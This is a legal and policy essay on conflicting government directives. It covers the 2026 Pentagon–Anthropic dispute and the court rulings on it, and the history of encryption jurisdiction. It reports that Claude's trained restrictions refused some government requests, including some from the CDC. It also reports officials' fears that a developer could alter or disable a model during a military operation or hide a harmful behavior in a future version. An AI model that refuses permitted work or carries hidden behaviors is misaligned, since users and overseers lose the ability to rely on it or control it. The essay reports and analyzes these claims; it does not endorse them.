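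Under the other approach, a state law conflicts with federal law if it would be an obstacle to what Congress wanted, even if a company could obey both. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000, also on FindLaw) concerned a federal rule that required carmakers to put airbags or other automatic restraints in some of their 1987 cars, starting with 10 percent. Alexis Geier hit a tree in a Honda without an airbag and argued that local law required one. Honda could have satisfied both laws by installing airbags. But the Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a mix of devices and a gradual start, partly to avoid a public backlash, so the Court held that a duty to install airbags would defeat the federal plan.

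An AI agency might similarly want developers to release a model in stages with different safeguards, so that it could compare the safeguards. Suppose another agency told every developer to use the strictest safeguards immediately. A developer could comply with both agencies if the staged plan let it choose its safeguards, but the first agency could no longer make its comparison.

The obstacle test has limits. In *Wyeth*, the Court gave little weight to the FDA's view that lawsuits like Levine's interfered with its work, because the agency had stated that view in the preamble to a rule without first inviting comment on it. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a later federal rule let carmakers choose between two kinds of seat belt for some rear seats. The Court still allowed a lawsuit claiming that Mazda should have chosen the safer kind, because no important government goal depended on carmakers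 keeping that choice.

### Why these tests do not carry over to two federal agencies

In preemption cases, a judge can apply the impossibility test, which asks whether a company can obey both state and federal law. If it cannot, federal law prevails under the Supremacy Clause. The Clause does not rank federal agencies such as Commerce and the Pentagon, so the test can help a developer recognize a conflict between their directives but not decide which one to obey.

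Some of the reasoning also depends on the states' special position. Courts hesitate to assume that Congress meant to displace state law, and the majority in *Wyeth* attributed this to respect for the states as "independent sovereigns". Commerce and the Pentagon are parts of one government, and neither owes the other that kind of respect.

The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola Co* (2014). A pomegranate juice company sued Coca-Cola under a federal law against misleading advertising over a "Pomegranate Blueberry" drink that was mostly apple and grape juice. Coca-Cola argued that a second federal law, under which the FDA regulates juice labels, blocked the suit. The Court let the suit proceed. "[T]his is not a pre-emption case," the justices wrote, as quoted in FDA Law Blog's *POM’s Lanham Act Claims Against Coca-Cola are Not Precluded*. They found preemption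 principles instructive but treated the dispute as a matter of interpreting two federal statutes.

Judges usually try hard to reconcile such statutes. A judge might, for instance, read an order to keep serving Americans as covering only those whose nationality the developer could confirm. In a part of *PLIVA* that only four justices joined, Clarence Thomas traced this habit to the eighteenth century. He argued that under the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail over state laws "to the Contrary notwithstanding", courts should not strain in the same way to reconcile state law with federal law. If he is right, courts should be slower to find a conflict between two federal laws than between a federal law and a state one.

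That reading might save the developer from a penalty, but it could come years too late to guide a decision the developer may have to make within hours. Levine received her injection in April 2000, and the Supreme Court decided her case in March 2009.

Another problem with the obstacle test is that it applies to state laws that frustrate the purposes of Congress, but two federal agencies may both be carrying out purposes that Congress gave them. Each is then an obstacle to the other. Since the agencies' missions diverge even when everyone behaves reasonably, a developer using this test would find conflicts almost everywhere.

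### What is wrong with conflicting orders

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller offered an explanation of why a government should not give orders that cannot all be obeyed. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he described a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. The three that matter most here are making rules that contradict each other, rules that demand the impossible, and rules that change too often for anyone to follow.

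Fuller thought that a total failure in any of the eight ways would leave a ruler with no legal system. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2022* (2022) also quotes him arguing that nobody can have a moral obligation to obey a rule that another rule of the same system contradicts. The course notes reconstruct his argument from the premise that a state has laws only if its subjects are morally obliged to obey them. That premise is doubtful, because an unjust tax can be a law even if nobody has a moral duty to pay it. An occasional clash between agencies is also far from a total failure. Neither objection affects the weaker claim that it is unfair to punish someone for disobeying when obedience was impossible.

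Fuller's framework also shows why agencies may not notice the unfairness. The developer could have followed the export agency's order or the supply agency's order on its own. It cannot follow both, but each agency issued only one of them. Reversals cause a different problem, because a developer can obey each new order as it comes but cannot sensibly plan a product, hire staff or sign a contract with a customer if the orders keep changing.

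A skeptic could object that most of these directives are not law in Fuller's sense. Fuller distinguished law, meaning general rules within which people arrange their own affairs, from managerial direction, in which a superior tells a subordinate how to carry out the superior's task. An is-informed letter names one company, and a contract term states what a customer wants from its supplier. Both look more like a manager's instructions than a statute, so it may be a mistake to judge them by standards meant for statutes.

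The objection is partly right, but it weakens the argument less than it might seem to. Fuller himself said that a manager's instructions also need to be consistent, possible to carry out and reasonably stable, or the work will not get done. The complaint is different, though, when the instructions are law. A customer that gives its supplier contradictory instructions is mostly wasting its own money, and the supplier can turn down a contract with impossible terms. A company cannot opt out of export law, and when disobeying one of the government's contradictory instructions can mean prison, the government is wronging the company as well as managing it badly.

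## When the government is both customer and regulator

Whether a developer may refuse a directive depends partly on whether officials are acting as a customer or a regulator. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials acted as both in one afternoon.

### Buyer and sovereign

As a buyer, the government can choose its suppliers and terms much as a private company does. A developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sell, and should then lose only the sale. If it signs, it must keep the promises it voluntarily made. As a sovereign, the government can issue orders that a developer must obey, if they are lawful, even though it never agreed to them. Officials therefore need a statute or a constitutional power to issue such an order, and they must follow the procedures that come with it.

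The Constitution also limits the government when it acts as a buyer, though less strictly than when it regulates. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county had ended its contract with a trash hauler who often criticized its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation, but told judges to weigh that protection against the government's interests as a customer.

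Some powers fall between the two roles. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require a company to accept and prioritize defense orders, so the government pays like a customer but the company cannot refuse. A supply-chain risk designation is a decision not to buy, but it also stops other companies from using the supplier in their work for the agency. In a boycott, officials go further and tell contractors that they will lose government business if they deal with a certain company at all, even on projects unrelated to the government.

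One way to sort such cases is to ask what the developer loses by refusing. If it loses only the agency's own business, officials are acting as buyers. If officials interfere with its sales to other customers or its freedom to stop selling, they are using sovereign power and should have to cite a law that authorizes it. This test is rough, because losing the Pentagon as a customer can hurt a developer more than a fine would, although no customer is obliged to keep buying from a supplier.

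### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. Pentagon staff worked under a looser usage policy than the public, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 they could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a human decision. Officials did not at first treat these exclusions as a danger, and they gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

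In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On January 9, Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services, which left little room for an exception.

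Amodei gave a different reason for each exclusion. He thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law did not reassure him. On weapons, he objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon said that, as a matter of principle, it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses, according to a statement quoted in O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for exceptions. Officials also thought the two categories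 were too nebulous, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Amodei replied that the exclusions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

Both accounts may be partly right. A ban on a category of use is not a veto over particular missions, but someone has to decide whether a mission falls into the category, and a commander may not have time to call a company. For example, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and officials took the question as a challenge. Amodei told them before the end of February that the company did not object to that use.

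Up to that point, each side was acting within its rights as a buyer or seller. If the Pentagon had simply let the contract lapse, Anthropic would have had little basis for a lawsuit.

### February 27 and the two designations

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential. Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

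At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency in a post to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He said he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency", with "major civil and criminal consequences", if the company was unhelpful in that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately, and said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

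An instruction to stop using a product is a customer's decision, but Hegseth's boycott and Trump's threat of criminal consequences were attempts to command. Neither man named a law that allowed them.

Hegseth's post also came close to creating a conflict between directives. He had told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon during the transition, but the Pentagon got much of its access to Claude through contractors' platforms. If no contractor could deal with Anthropic, the company could not keep providing that access. The obvious solution was to read the boycott as exempting the transition, but Hegseth had not written that.

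The formal paperwork followed within a week. Hegseth signed two designations dated March 3, under two statutes that are easy to confuse.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense | The head of an agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Nature of the risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of information technology |
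| What the agency can do | Keep the supplier out of work on national security systems | Keep the supplier out of the agency's contracts and out of subcontracts for its work |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | In advance, unless national security is urgent |
| Court | District court | The D.C. Circuit only |

Both statutes require the official to find that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

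OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified military systems within hours of the February 27 posts. It said it had sought similar protections on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But it later had to amend the agreement, and Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". It is unclear how much OpenAI's protections restrict the Pentagon in practice.

### Other officials kept working with Anthropic

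Michael was still negotiating after the designation. On March 4, two days after describing Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

By April the White House was discussing how civilian agencies might get access to the Mythos model. One administration official told Axios that "there's progress with the White House" but none with the Pentagon. The same official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic, and that a department worried about attacks on the power grid has little reason to care about limits on autonomous weapons. Another official complained that the company was using "fear tactics" about hacking to win allies in government.

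The Pentagon was also divided. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), which appears to be a New York Times story republished by ChinaTechNews, reports that the NSA was allowed to keep using Anthropic's products despite the ban. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. An official who had recently left said that shutting the model off would have been "unilateral disarmament".

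In mid-July, the Air Force sent a letter telling many of the biggest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from all the software they used for weapons and control systems by September 1, or risk their business with the Pentagon. Within a month, the contractors heard that they could disregard the letter for now. A contractor that had acted promptly may have spent money replacing software it could have kept, while one that had delayed lost nothing, which gives suppliers a reason to delay when they receive the next directive.

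The disagreement was public by September. On September 2, Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that Michael posted the next day that the company "is still a designated supply chain risk". "It seems contradictory because it is," Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told the outlet. The Federal Communications Commission had placed orders for Claude in May and July.

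Anthropic could sell to the agencies that wanted Claude and stay out of the contracts that excluded it, so these statements did not put it under conflicting directives. The NSA's use of Claude also doesn't prove that the Pentagon's fears were invented, since a department might reasonably trust its best technical staff with a product it would keep out of a missile system. But if the NSA could manage the risk by supervising the model closely, that looks like a less intrusive measure, and Hegseth had found that no such measure was reasonably available.

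### The San Francisco ruling

Anthropic sued in federal court in San Francisco to challenge the section 3252 designation, the boycott and Trump's instruction to the agencies. Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked all three on March 26 and ruled for the company on August 27.

The judge began her analysis of the statutes with the boycott. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized it and asked her to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote, but she refused. The Pentagon can quietly decline to hire contractors who disobey the Secretary, so they had reason to comply even though he lacked statutory authority.

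Lin then found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. The definition covers adversaries who sabotage or subvert a system, which she read as covert acts, so it did not cover a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She also noted that the Pentagon already had ordinary ways to stop buying Claude, and that Anthropic had offered to help.

The Pentagon had skipped required steps as well. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but his department's records contained no discussion of any. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

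The government's whole written case was his four-page memo, in which he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government's lawyers argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version. They said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model and decides when to install it.

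The lawyers had a point about opacity, since testing cannot rule out every hidden behavior. But the same is true of the models the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's competitors. As Lin observed, trust was therefore the only thing that set Anthropic apart. A buyer may refuse to deal with people it distrusts for almost any reason, but section 3252 requires more than distrust.

On the First Amendment, Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public. Michael had written that the risk increased as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government asked her to apply the more lenient *Umbehr* standard for contractors. She declined because a boycott and a public denunciation were acts of sovereign power, meant to make an example of one company. She added that the government would have lost under that standard too.

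Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a risk and barring it from federal work. The Pentagon had shown no urgency that would excuse skipping these steps, and Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote access immediately.

The government won on one claim. Anthropic had argued that the President had no power to tell agencies to stop using its products, and Lin found that the company had not shown this. She also did not order anyone to buy Claude, and the Pentagon remained free to end its contracts by lawful means.

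### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Anthropic challenged the designation on March 9 in the federal appeals court in Washington, the only court Congress allows to hear challenges under section 4713. On April 8 the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the challenge. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3, and Anthropic challenged that decision too, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

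Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on September 25, 2026. He began with the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which he wrote had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. These incidents, together with the dispute over the overseas operation, left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

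Lin had considered one such episode and concluded little from it. The ordinary commercial model had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The two courts considered different mechanisms. Lin was right that Anthropic cannot switch off an installed model, but a company does not need remote access if it has already trained the model to refuse. However, testing before installation should often reveal a trained refusal.

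The majority's legal argument depended on the words "manipulate" and "deny" in section 4713. Anthropic said that the statute required bad intent because Congress was worried about hostile actors. Katsas disagreed, reasoning that to manipulate can mean simply to arrange or control skillfully, and to deny can mean to decline to allow. In a passage quoted by CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), he said that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case.

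Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She read the statute as aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a certain danger as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

Her reading seems better, though the question is close. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, so readers would normally take it to mean something similar. If controlling how a product works counts as manipulation, a vendor whose software locks out unlicensed users could be a supply-chain risk. The majority can respond that Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one item in the list and that a person can extract data without malice.

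The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice in urgent national security cases, and the judges found that the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly and then heard its objections. The company received the notice on March 4 and the determination on March 19, according to its brief (Anthropic, 2026). On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

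The February 24 ultimatum supports the majority here, because Hegseth made the designation a penalty for refusing the term. Lin's view better explains the ban on all commerce with Anthropic and the complaints about its statements to the press, which a disagreement over contract terms does not account for. Plausibly, the refusal triggered the exclusion, and anger at the company's criticism made the response so broad.

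### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different actions under different statutes, and neither has authority over the other. Lin could find that Anthropic is not an "adversary" under section 3252 without contradicting Katsas, who found that it is a "person" who might manipulate a system under section 4713. Their accounts of the Pentagon's motives are harder to reconcile, but each judgment controls only the actions before that court.

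Lin's judgment removed the section 3252 designation and the boycott, but the section 4713 designation remains in force. A military contractor must therefore keep Anthropic, even as a subcontractor, out of the Pentagon work that this designation covers. The contractor can still use Claude for commercial customers and for other agencies that permit it. Microsoft's lawyers made roughly the same distinction in March and decided that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Lockheed Martin chose to look for other suppliers.

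The difficult cases are those in which an employee uses Claude as a tool and delivers only the result. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Justice Department told Lin a contractor could use Claude under a general license to write software for a Pentagon security system. But the department was describing the section 3252 designation, which no longer exists. A contractor relying on this assurance today would have a statement about the wrong statute, and should ask its contracting officer for a written answer. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggest contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Dropping them would be safest for a company that depends on defense work, but it would also give the Pentagon much of the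 boycott that Lin struck down.

Both disputes may continue. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the judges will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios reported in August, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, that the government was expected to appeal Lin's judgment, but it is unclear whether the government has done so.

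### What NSPM-11 requires of AI contracts

Trump signed NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security, on June 5, while both cases were pending. Its rules against vendors that disable or change a system in use, or that repeatedly defy its policies, gave the other national security agencies much of what the Pentagon had wanted from Anthropic. A company can lose its contracts for repeatedly limiting the government's use of its technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Agencies must also bring in several competing vendors quickly, so that no single vendor can hold up the government's work.

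The memorandum addresses both of Anthropic's exclusions but adopts neither. In it, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons and prohibited unlawful domestic surveillance. That prohibition does little to meet Amodei's objection, which was to surveillance that the law does not yet forbid. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official who wrote part of the Council's assessment, argues that Congress should set these limits because the memorandum does not specify who decides what is lawful.

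NSPM-11 is formally a procurement policy, so a developer that objects can decline to sign. The D.C. Circuit's decision makes declining riskier. A developer that trains its limits into a model could lose a contract and also face a designation, which would affect its part in other companies' Pentagon work.

If soldiers and the public used the same system, a developer that does sign could not safely respond to an order like the one Commerce issued in June by shutting everything down. It would need to run the military's copy separately so that it could shut down the public service without cutting off the Pentagon.

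## Which agency has authority: the encryption disputes

An agency has jurisdiction over a matter if the law lets it decide that matter, whether or not its staff have the most expertise. In encryption, jurisdiction and expertise have been split between agencies for about forty years. The NSA has long employed most of the government's cryptographers, but Congress and presidents gave many decisions about civilian encryption to other bodies, chiefly the Commerce Department. A developer that confuses jurisdiction with expertise may obey advice it was free to reject, or rely on approval from an office that lacked the expertise to judge the matter.

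### Who sets civilian standards

In 1984 President Reagan put the NSA's director in charge of securing government computers, including some that held only unclassified information. Many in Congress did not want a secretive military agency setting rules for civilian offices. In the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress made the Commerce Department agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) responsible for setting standards for unclassified federal systems. The NSA kept authority over classified systems and some military ones. NIST was to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate but make its own decisions.

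NIST had few cryptographers, and in March 1989 it signed a memorandum with the NSA that gave the NSA more influence over civilian standards. The agencies set up a working group, with three members from each, that had to review proposed security techniques before they were made public. If the group could not agree within 60 days, either agency could take the matter to the secretaries of Commerce and Defense, and from there it could go to the President. Neither agency could act on the issue until it was resolved, so the NSA could delay a civilian standard even though it could not issue one. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1994 that the memorandum appeared to give the NSA more authority than the act was meant to give it.

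The first big product of this arrangement was a standard for digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. NIST proposed it in 1991 under its own name, but the NSA had designed the algorithm. Critics objected that the proposed 512-bit keys were too short, and NIST raised the limit to 1,024 bits before adopting the standard in 1994.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting police with legal authorization listen in. Each chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy in two halves, one at NIST and one at the Treasury. During a call, the chip also sent a packet of data that investigators with both halves could use to work out the key to that call.

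NIST issued the standard in February 1994, although almost all of the several hundred public comments opposed it. The NSA had designed the cipher and classified it, so NIST was asking companies to trust a design it could not show them. The administration let five outside cryptographers examine the cipher, and they found no significant risk that anyone would break it soon. But in 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a weakness in another part of the system. The receiving chip checked the packet with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random packets until one passed, then use the NSA's cipher while leaving police with a useless packet.

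Clipper was formally voluntary, but officials persuaded AT&T to use it in a telephone scrambler that the company had developed with an ordinary cipher. Few private customers wanted a telephone to which the government held a key, so AT&T lost much of its market, and the government bought most of the devices.

### Export control moves from State to Commerce

The administration had more leverage over exports. The State Department treated most encryption as a munition, so companies needed its permission to sell products with strong encryption abroad. The department relied heavily on the NSA's advice. Since American companies preferred to sell the same product everywhere, export rules also affected what Americans could buy.

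The rules depended mostly on key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so finding a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work as finding a 40-bit one.

| From | Who decided | What a company could normally sell abroad to the general public |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | State; Commerce for weak mass-market software | 40-bit keys |
| End of 1996 | Commerce, with other departments reviewing | 56-bit keys, if the company promised to build products that let the authorities recover keys |
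| End of 1998 | Commerce | 56-bit keys without that promise |
| January 2000 | Commerce | Keys of any length, after one technical review |

President Clinton ordered the transfer to Commerce in November 1996. Software companies had long wanted to deal with Commerce, which was supposed to promote trade. But the President also let the Justice Department help review encryption licenses, and the Pentagon kept its role in the reviews, so the FBI and the NSA could still press their objections through their parent departments. Today's license review grew out of this arrangement.

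The policy eventually changed because weak encryption became hard to defend. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Foreign companies were selling stronger products, and many members of Congress supported bills to relax the controls. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export strong encryption to most private customers, and let programmers post source code online if they notified the government.

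The NSA knew more than anyone about what it would lose if foreigners had strong encryption, but officials could not judge from that knowledge alone how much the loss mattered compared with bank security or software sales. In 1996 a National Research Council committee recommended looser controls. Thirteen of its 16 members had received classified briefings, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably without seeing the secrets. Their conclusion weakens the argument that the most knowledgeable agency should decide the policy.

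### Karn and Bernstein go to court

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, tested the limits of the State Department's jurisdiction by asking whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several ciphers. State replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a disk with the same code. State said he needed a license for it because the disk put each program in a separate file that someone could easily turn into working software.

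The rule probably would not have stopped the foreign intelligence services that most worried the NSA, because they could have had someone type in the code. The distinction did have some logic, since a disk saves the user that typing.

Karn sued, and a judge ruled against him in March 1996. The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the government's decision to put an item on the munitions list, and the judge rejected Karn's free speech claim. While his appeal was pending, Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so the appeals court sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new rules, which kept the same distinction between books and disks.

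Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had more success. In 1993 he asked State about an encryption program he had written and an academic paper explaining it. State answered that everything he had submitted was a munition. He sued in 1995, and State then said it had not meant to include the paper.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in 1996 that source code is speech, and later that year that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. Within weeks, the Commerce Department took over licensing and issued its own rules, and Bernstein had to challenge those too. Patel ruled for him again in 1997, and an appeals court agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case with more judges. Commerce relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place, and the case ended in 2003 without a binding appellate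 ruling on the controls Bernstein had fought.

Bernstein probably helped persuade the government to give way, but he spent eight years in court. The two cases also show that challenging jurisdiction is difficult in practice, because the President can move a matter from one department to another much faster than a court can decide a case. A developer who wins against the old department may have to start again with the new one. *Bernstein* does not settle whether model weights are speech, because Patel's reasoning concerned source code that people can read, and people rarely read model weights, which are billions of numbers, to learn what their author thinks.

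### What companies did while the agencies argued

Many companies made separate domestic and export versions of their products. Netscape sold a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message protected by the export version, using spare time on about 120 workstations and two supercomputers. Foreign customers got worse security, and Netscape had to maintain and explain two products.

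To comply with the export rules, programmers built support for weak ciphers into the software that connects browsers to websites, and many websites never removed it. In 2015, fifteen years after Commerce had stopped requiring 512-bit export keys, researchers described an attack called Logjam that forced browsers and websites to use them. About 8 percent of the million most popular domains were vulnerable. A developer that weakens a product to satisfy an agency should plan how to remove the weakness when the agency drops the requirement.

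Lotus, a subsidiary of IBM, tried a compromise with Notes, its email and document-sharing software for companies. From 1996, the export edition used 64-bit keys but attached 24 bits of each key to the message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. The NSA therefore had to try at most 2⁴⁰ possible keys, about 17 million times fewer than the 2⁶⁴ an ordinary attacker faced.

This protected foreign customers as well as a plain 40-bit key did against the NSA, and far better against everyone else. But Lotus had built a foreign intelligence agency's access into their mail. Although Lotus had announced the arrangement publicly, the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported in 1997 that Sweden's parliament and tax authority used the export edition, apparently without understanding what the NSA could do. Lotus obtained its license, but it lost some trust and had to depend on the NSA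 to keep the agency's key safe.

The makers of PGP, a popular encryption program, used the exemption for printed material that Karn had exposed. They printed the source code in books and lawfully exported them in 1997. Volunteers in Europe then scanned thousands of pages to rebuild the program. The process was slow, but it gave customers abroad the full-strength product.

### The Dual_EC standard

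Companies that follow a standard rely on the agency that issued it, and may also rely on another agency they never dealt with. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption software uses to make its keys. The NSA had developed and promoted it.

The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. It outputs most of the digits of the horizontal coordinate of the point sQ, then uses the horizontal coordinate of sP as its next secret number. Normally nobody can work out the next secret number from the output. But if whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ, they can multiply sQ by d to get sP, which gives them the next secret number. The output leaves out 16 bits of sQ's coordinate, so an attacker has to try at most 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. The attacker can then predict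 all the later random numbers and the keys made from them.

Two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing d, and nobody outside the agency can prove that it does. NIST kept the standard. In 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the agency had deliberately weakened a standard, and NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC. Reuters then reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

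The network equipment maker Juniper had used Dual_EC with its own value of Q. In 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorized code in its software, and researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. Whoever did this could probably read traffic that Juniper's customers believed was private, so a back door meant for one agency can also be used by anyone able to alter it.

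The NSA has also used its influence to strengthen standards. In 1995 it had NIST make a small change to a standard method for computing the digital fingerprint of a file, without explaining why. Three years later, French cryptographers found an attack that worked on the old version but not on the new one. When the NSA did not explain a change, a company could not tell whether the change made it more or less secure.

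An advisory committee that reviewed NIST's work in 2014 said of the NSA's advice that NIST had to be "in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". It did not tell NIST to stop consulting the NSA. That seems right, because jurisdiction is of little use to an agency that cannot evaluate what experts tell it. A developer relying on an agency's approval should ask whether the agency can do so.

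### Apple and the FBI

In February 2016 the FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode, and gave the company five business days to object. She acted under the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. Apple objected that the software could endanger other customers' phones.

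Less than two weeks later, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug case. He concluded that the act did not let a court give investigators a power Congress had considered and declined to give them. The dispute was about whether a judge had jurisdiction to make Apple write the software, which an expert on iPhones could not settle by explaining what the software would do.

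The two judges disagreed, but Apple was not under conflicting directives in the sense used here. The judges were considering different phones, and Orenstein only declined to order Apple to help. Apple could have obeyed Pym's order without violating Orenstein's ruling.

Officials also disagreed. The FBI's director, James Comey, defended the request, while Defense Secretary Ash Carter said in March that he was "not a believer in backdoors". Terrell McSweeny, an FTC commissioner, had already warned against requiring companies to weaken their security. The FTC sues companies whose products protect customers poorly, so it had reason to worry about a precedent that would force companies to make such products.

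Neither dispute produced a final ruling. The FBI paid an outside company to get into the California phone and dropped its case in March, and in Brooklyn someone gave investigators the passcode. The FBI had told a judge that it needed Apple's help before it had finished asking its own experts. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the head of one FBI technical unit had known a contractor was close to a solution, but nobody had asked that unit for help until shortly before the government went to court.

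### The December 2026 disclosures

AI developers have since become codebreaking experts themselves. At first they published their findings. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. The attacks did not threaten systems in use.

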